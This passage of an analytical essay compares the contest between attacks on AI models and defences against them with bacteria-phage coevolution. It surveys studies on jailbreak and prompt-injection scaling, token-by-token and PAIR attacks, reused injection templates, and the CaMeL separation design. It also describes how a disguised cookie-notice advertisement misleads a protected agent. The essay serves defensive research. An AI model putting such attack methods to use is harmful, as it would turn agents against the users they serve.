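where A is the attack compute, D is the defence compute, k depends on the size of the model, and β was below 1 for every model size. If β were 0.7, for example, ten doublings of defence compute would multiply the attacker's bill by only 128 while multiplying the defender's by 1,024. At a fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their spending.

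Larger models raised k, so attackers needed more compute against the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. Their comparison leaves out how often each side must use that compute. The attacker in these experiments computed a new attack for every text, whereas a developer trains once and protects every user. An attack that works on many texts would remove much of the developer's advantage.

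Model size also makes less difference against attacks that need little computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to make models comply with half of a set of harmful requests. A method that adjusts an attack token by token, using the model's internal workings, needed 20 times as much computation against a 7-billion-parameter model as against one with half a billion. Most of that increase arose because the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run, and the attack needed only slightly more steps. For the jailbreak templates, the increase was 2.8-fold.

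An attack's success also depends on the attacker's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and defending models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the defender was more capable than the attacker. A company that keeps its best model private therefore has an advantage over attackers who must use weaker ones. The advantage shrinks when attackers can use a comparable model or when skilled people carry out the attack.

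Defenders can also use more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, in models that handle both images and text, this helped most when training had already made the model robust. If the same is true of language models, extra computation would most help developers that have already trained their models to be robust.

### Storing every known attack

A bacterium with CRISPR carries a limited record of past phage and can lose old entries as it gains new ones. But a developer can keep every attack it has seen and train on all of them, as Howe and colleagues did with their pool. In Core War, training against a longer history of opponents made rock-paper-scissors cycles much rarer. Complete archives should therefore make cycling rarer in AI than in bacteria.

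However, the archive stores attacks, and each new model still has to learn to resist them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested two successive versions of Grok in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). By combining known techniques, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four areas. Timm and colleagues also expect companies to block the exact wording of widely shared attacks, which leaves room for new versions of the same idea. The Go defender similarly learned to beat particular rings but not rings in general.

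Safety training can reduce one weakness while increasing another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal, fell from 98% to 75%, while that of the token-by-token attack rose from 36% to 67%. If attackers switched to the token-by-token attack and the developer then retrained against it alone, the contest could start to cycle even with a complete archive. Training on both kinds of attack together would make this less likely.

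### Millions of users on a few models

Bacteria in one flask often differ in which phages they resist, so a phage that gets into one cell may fail against its neighbour. But millions of people use identical copies of a few AI models, so an attack that works for one user may work for all of them. Attackers already reuse their work heavily. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

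A shared model also lets a developer protect all its users at once. A useful mutation takes many generations to spread through a bacterial population, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy almost immediately, so speed matters more than variety. Suppose an attack costs $14,000 to find and earns $2,000 a day. The attacker breaks even after a week, but loses $8,000 if the developer blocks the attack after three days. The developer could deter this attacker by making attacks harder to find or by blocking them sooner.

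Developers can regain some of the benefit of variety inside one product. Cunningham and colleagues found that their simple detector and their separate filter tended to miss different attacks. Combining them worked better than combining two separate filters, whose mistakes overlapped more.

### Removing the ability that an attack exploits

Bacteria can keep phage out by losing the receptor to which the phage attach. The closest equivalent in AI is to stop untrusted text from choosing what an agent does. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe it, the design works in four steps:

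1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, security rules check these labels and either allow the action or block it.

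Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. Hidden text in the email might contain an instruction to delete the user's files, but the planning model never receives that text, and the plan contains no step for deleting files. The text could still supply a false address. Separating the two models does not prevent that, so the labels and rules must prevent it.

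Most other defences try to recognise attacks, and an attacker can often escape them by rewording, much as a phage can escape CRISPR by changing one letter of its DNA. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new injections for each defence, and these succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that had stopped a fixed set of injections. Rewording alone cannot defeat CaMeL if its security rules are correct.

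*CapLite* (2026) tested several such designs on 15 models, with a focus on small ones. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, the study's own design, let none through, and its agents were as useful as CaMeL's at less than a fifth of the cost. Three less strict designs let through between 214 and 676 attacks, but their agents completed 6 to 12 percentage points more of their tasks under attack than CapLite's did. Strict separation is therefore getting cheaper to run, but it still makes agents less useful.

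The size of that loss depends on the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an agent's performance with CaMeL as comparable to its performance without it on AgentDojo, a standard test of office-style tasks. *AutoDojo* found that, for four of five models, CaMeL reduced performance on harmless tasks more than any other defence did.

The loss is larger when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents and reports that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the agent gets five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the agent completed only 28% of the tasks. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, whereas a similar design that plans one step at a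 time used 29.6 times as many. Better planning models completed more tasks, so the loss should shrink as models improve.

Losing a receptor can also deprive a bacterium of something useful, such as the pili that some bacteria use to hold on to leaves. CaMeL has a similar drawback, because an agent that never takes instructions from what it reads cannot carry out a request such as "do what my manager's email says".

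Attackers can switch methods, much as a phage can sometimes switch to another receptor. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get their agent to click on it, because the agent's plan already included a step for closing such notices. The attacker cannot add an action to the plan, but can still mislead the agent about when or where to perform a planned one. Defences that prevent added actions may therefore end the contest over planted commands while the contest over false information continues.

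### Objections to the comparison with microbes

Unlike evolution, developers can plan ahead. OpenAI can train against an attack before any criminal thinks of it, and a developer can make two changes at once even if neither helps by itself. But attackers also plan, so foresight speeds up both sides and doesn't necessarily end the contest. In the two-attack game, players who assumed that the opponent's latest change would continue moved towards an equilibrium, while ordinary learners circled. Foresight is therefore a good reason to expect less cycling in AI than in microbes, but not to rule out escalation or settling.

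New abilities keep creating new weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's agent mode "expands the security threat surface", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. Microsoft found attempts to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories, which would have had no lasting effect on an assistant without a memory. On this view, attack and defence can never settle, because developers keep changing what there is to attack.

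The comparison can still hold for each ability separately. Suppose attacks on a new ability succeed 50% of the time at launch, and that this rate halves every three months. If a company adds an ability every year, attacks on the newest one succeed 17% of the time on average. If it adds one every six months, the average is 27%. In both cases, the average stays the same from one launch to the next, even though each ability gets steadily safer. The microbial results may therefore describe how defences improve after each launch, while the pace of launches determines how exposed users are overall.

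Attackers also come back after a defeat, whereas a phage that dies out in a sealed flask is gone for good. This is a strong objection to using laboratory extinctions, such as the 44 cultures in which *Streptococcus* outlasted its phage, to predict that prompt injection will disappear. A closer parallel is the experiment in which Castledine's team added fresh phage every day and neither side won. For AI, a defender's victory would more plausibly mean that most attacks are no longer profitable, as with email spam. The developer would still have to maintain its defences, because attackers could return as soon as it relaxed them. Google expects automation to make attacks cheaper, which would bring some attackers back even if defences stayed the same.

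An AI model may gain a web browser, a memory or a much larger network between rounds of attack and defence. In the microbial experiments, the bacteria could change only through mutations in the genes they started with, so the results cannot show what happens when a defender gains a major new component. The nearest case is phage lambda, which began a long arms race after it gained the ability to use a second receptor, but that changed the attacker rather than the host. Biologists could test the effect of changing the host by inserting a gene for a new surface protein into the bacteria halfway through an experiment, then exposing them to a phage that can use the protein as a receptor.

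Howe and colleagues ran a similar test on AI models by training classifiers against attacks at the end of a text and then moving the attack. When it appeared nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When it appeared at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. GPT-5.6 did better on coding agents, which OpenAI had left out of its robustness training, but strong attacks on unfamiliar tasks still often worked. Old resistance therefore helps somewhat with a new ability, and probably helps less the more that ability differs from the old ones.

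| Condition | State in AI today | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generality | Low and falling for the best filters and the largest models; high for small models and very strict defences | Escalation where costs are low; cycling or a partial defence where they are high |
| Encounter rate | Low for each user, high for each company, and as high as the developer chooses in training | Escalation |
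| Supply of new variants | Large on both sides; attackers gain more from extra compute at a fixed model size, but larger models narrow the gap | Escalation |
| Memory | Complete archives of known attacks, but uneven resistance from one model to the next | Escalation, with less cycling than in microbes |
| Shared models | One attack can reach millions of users, and one update can protect them all | Short bursts of successful attacks, then settling if updates are fast |
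| Removing an exploited ability | Nearly complete protection against planted commands, with a loss of usefulness and weaker protection against false information | Settling for planted commands |
| New abilities | Frequent, with only partial transfer of old resistance | Renewed escalation after each launch |
| Return of defeated attackers | Easy, and likely to get cheaper | A stable balance that the developer must maintain, not a final victory |
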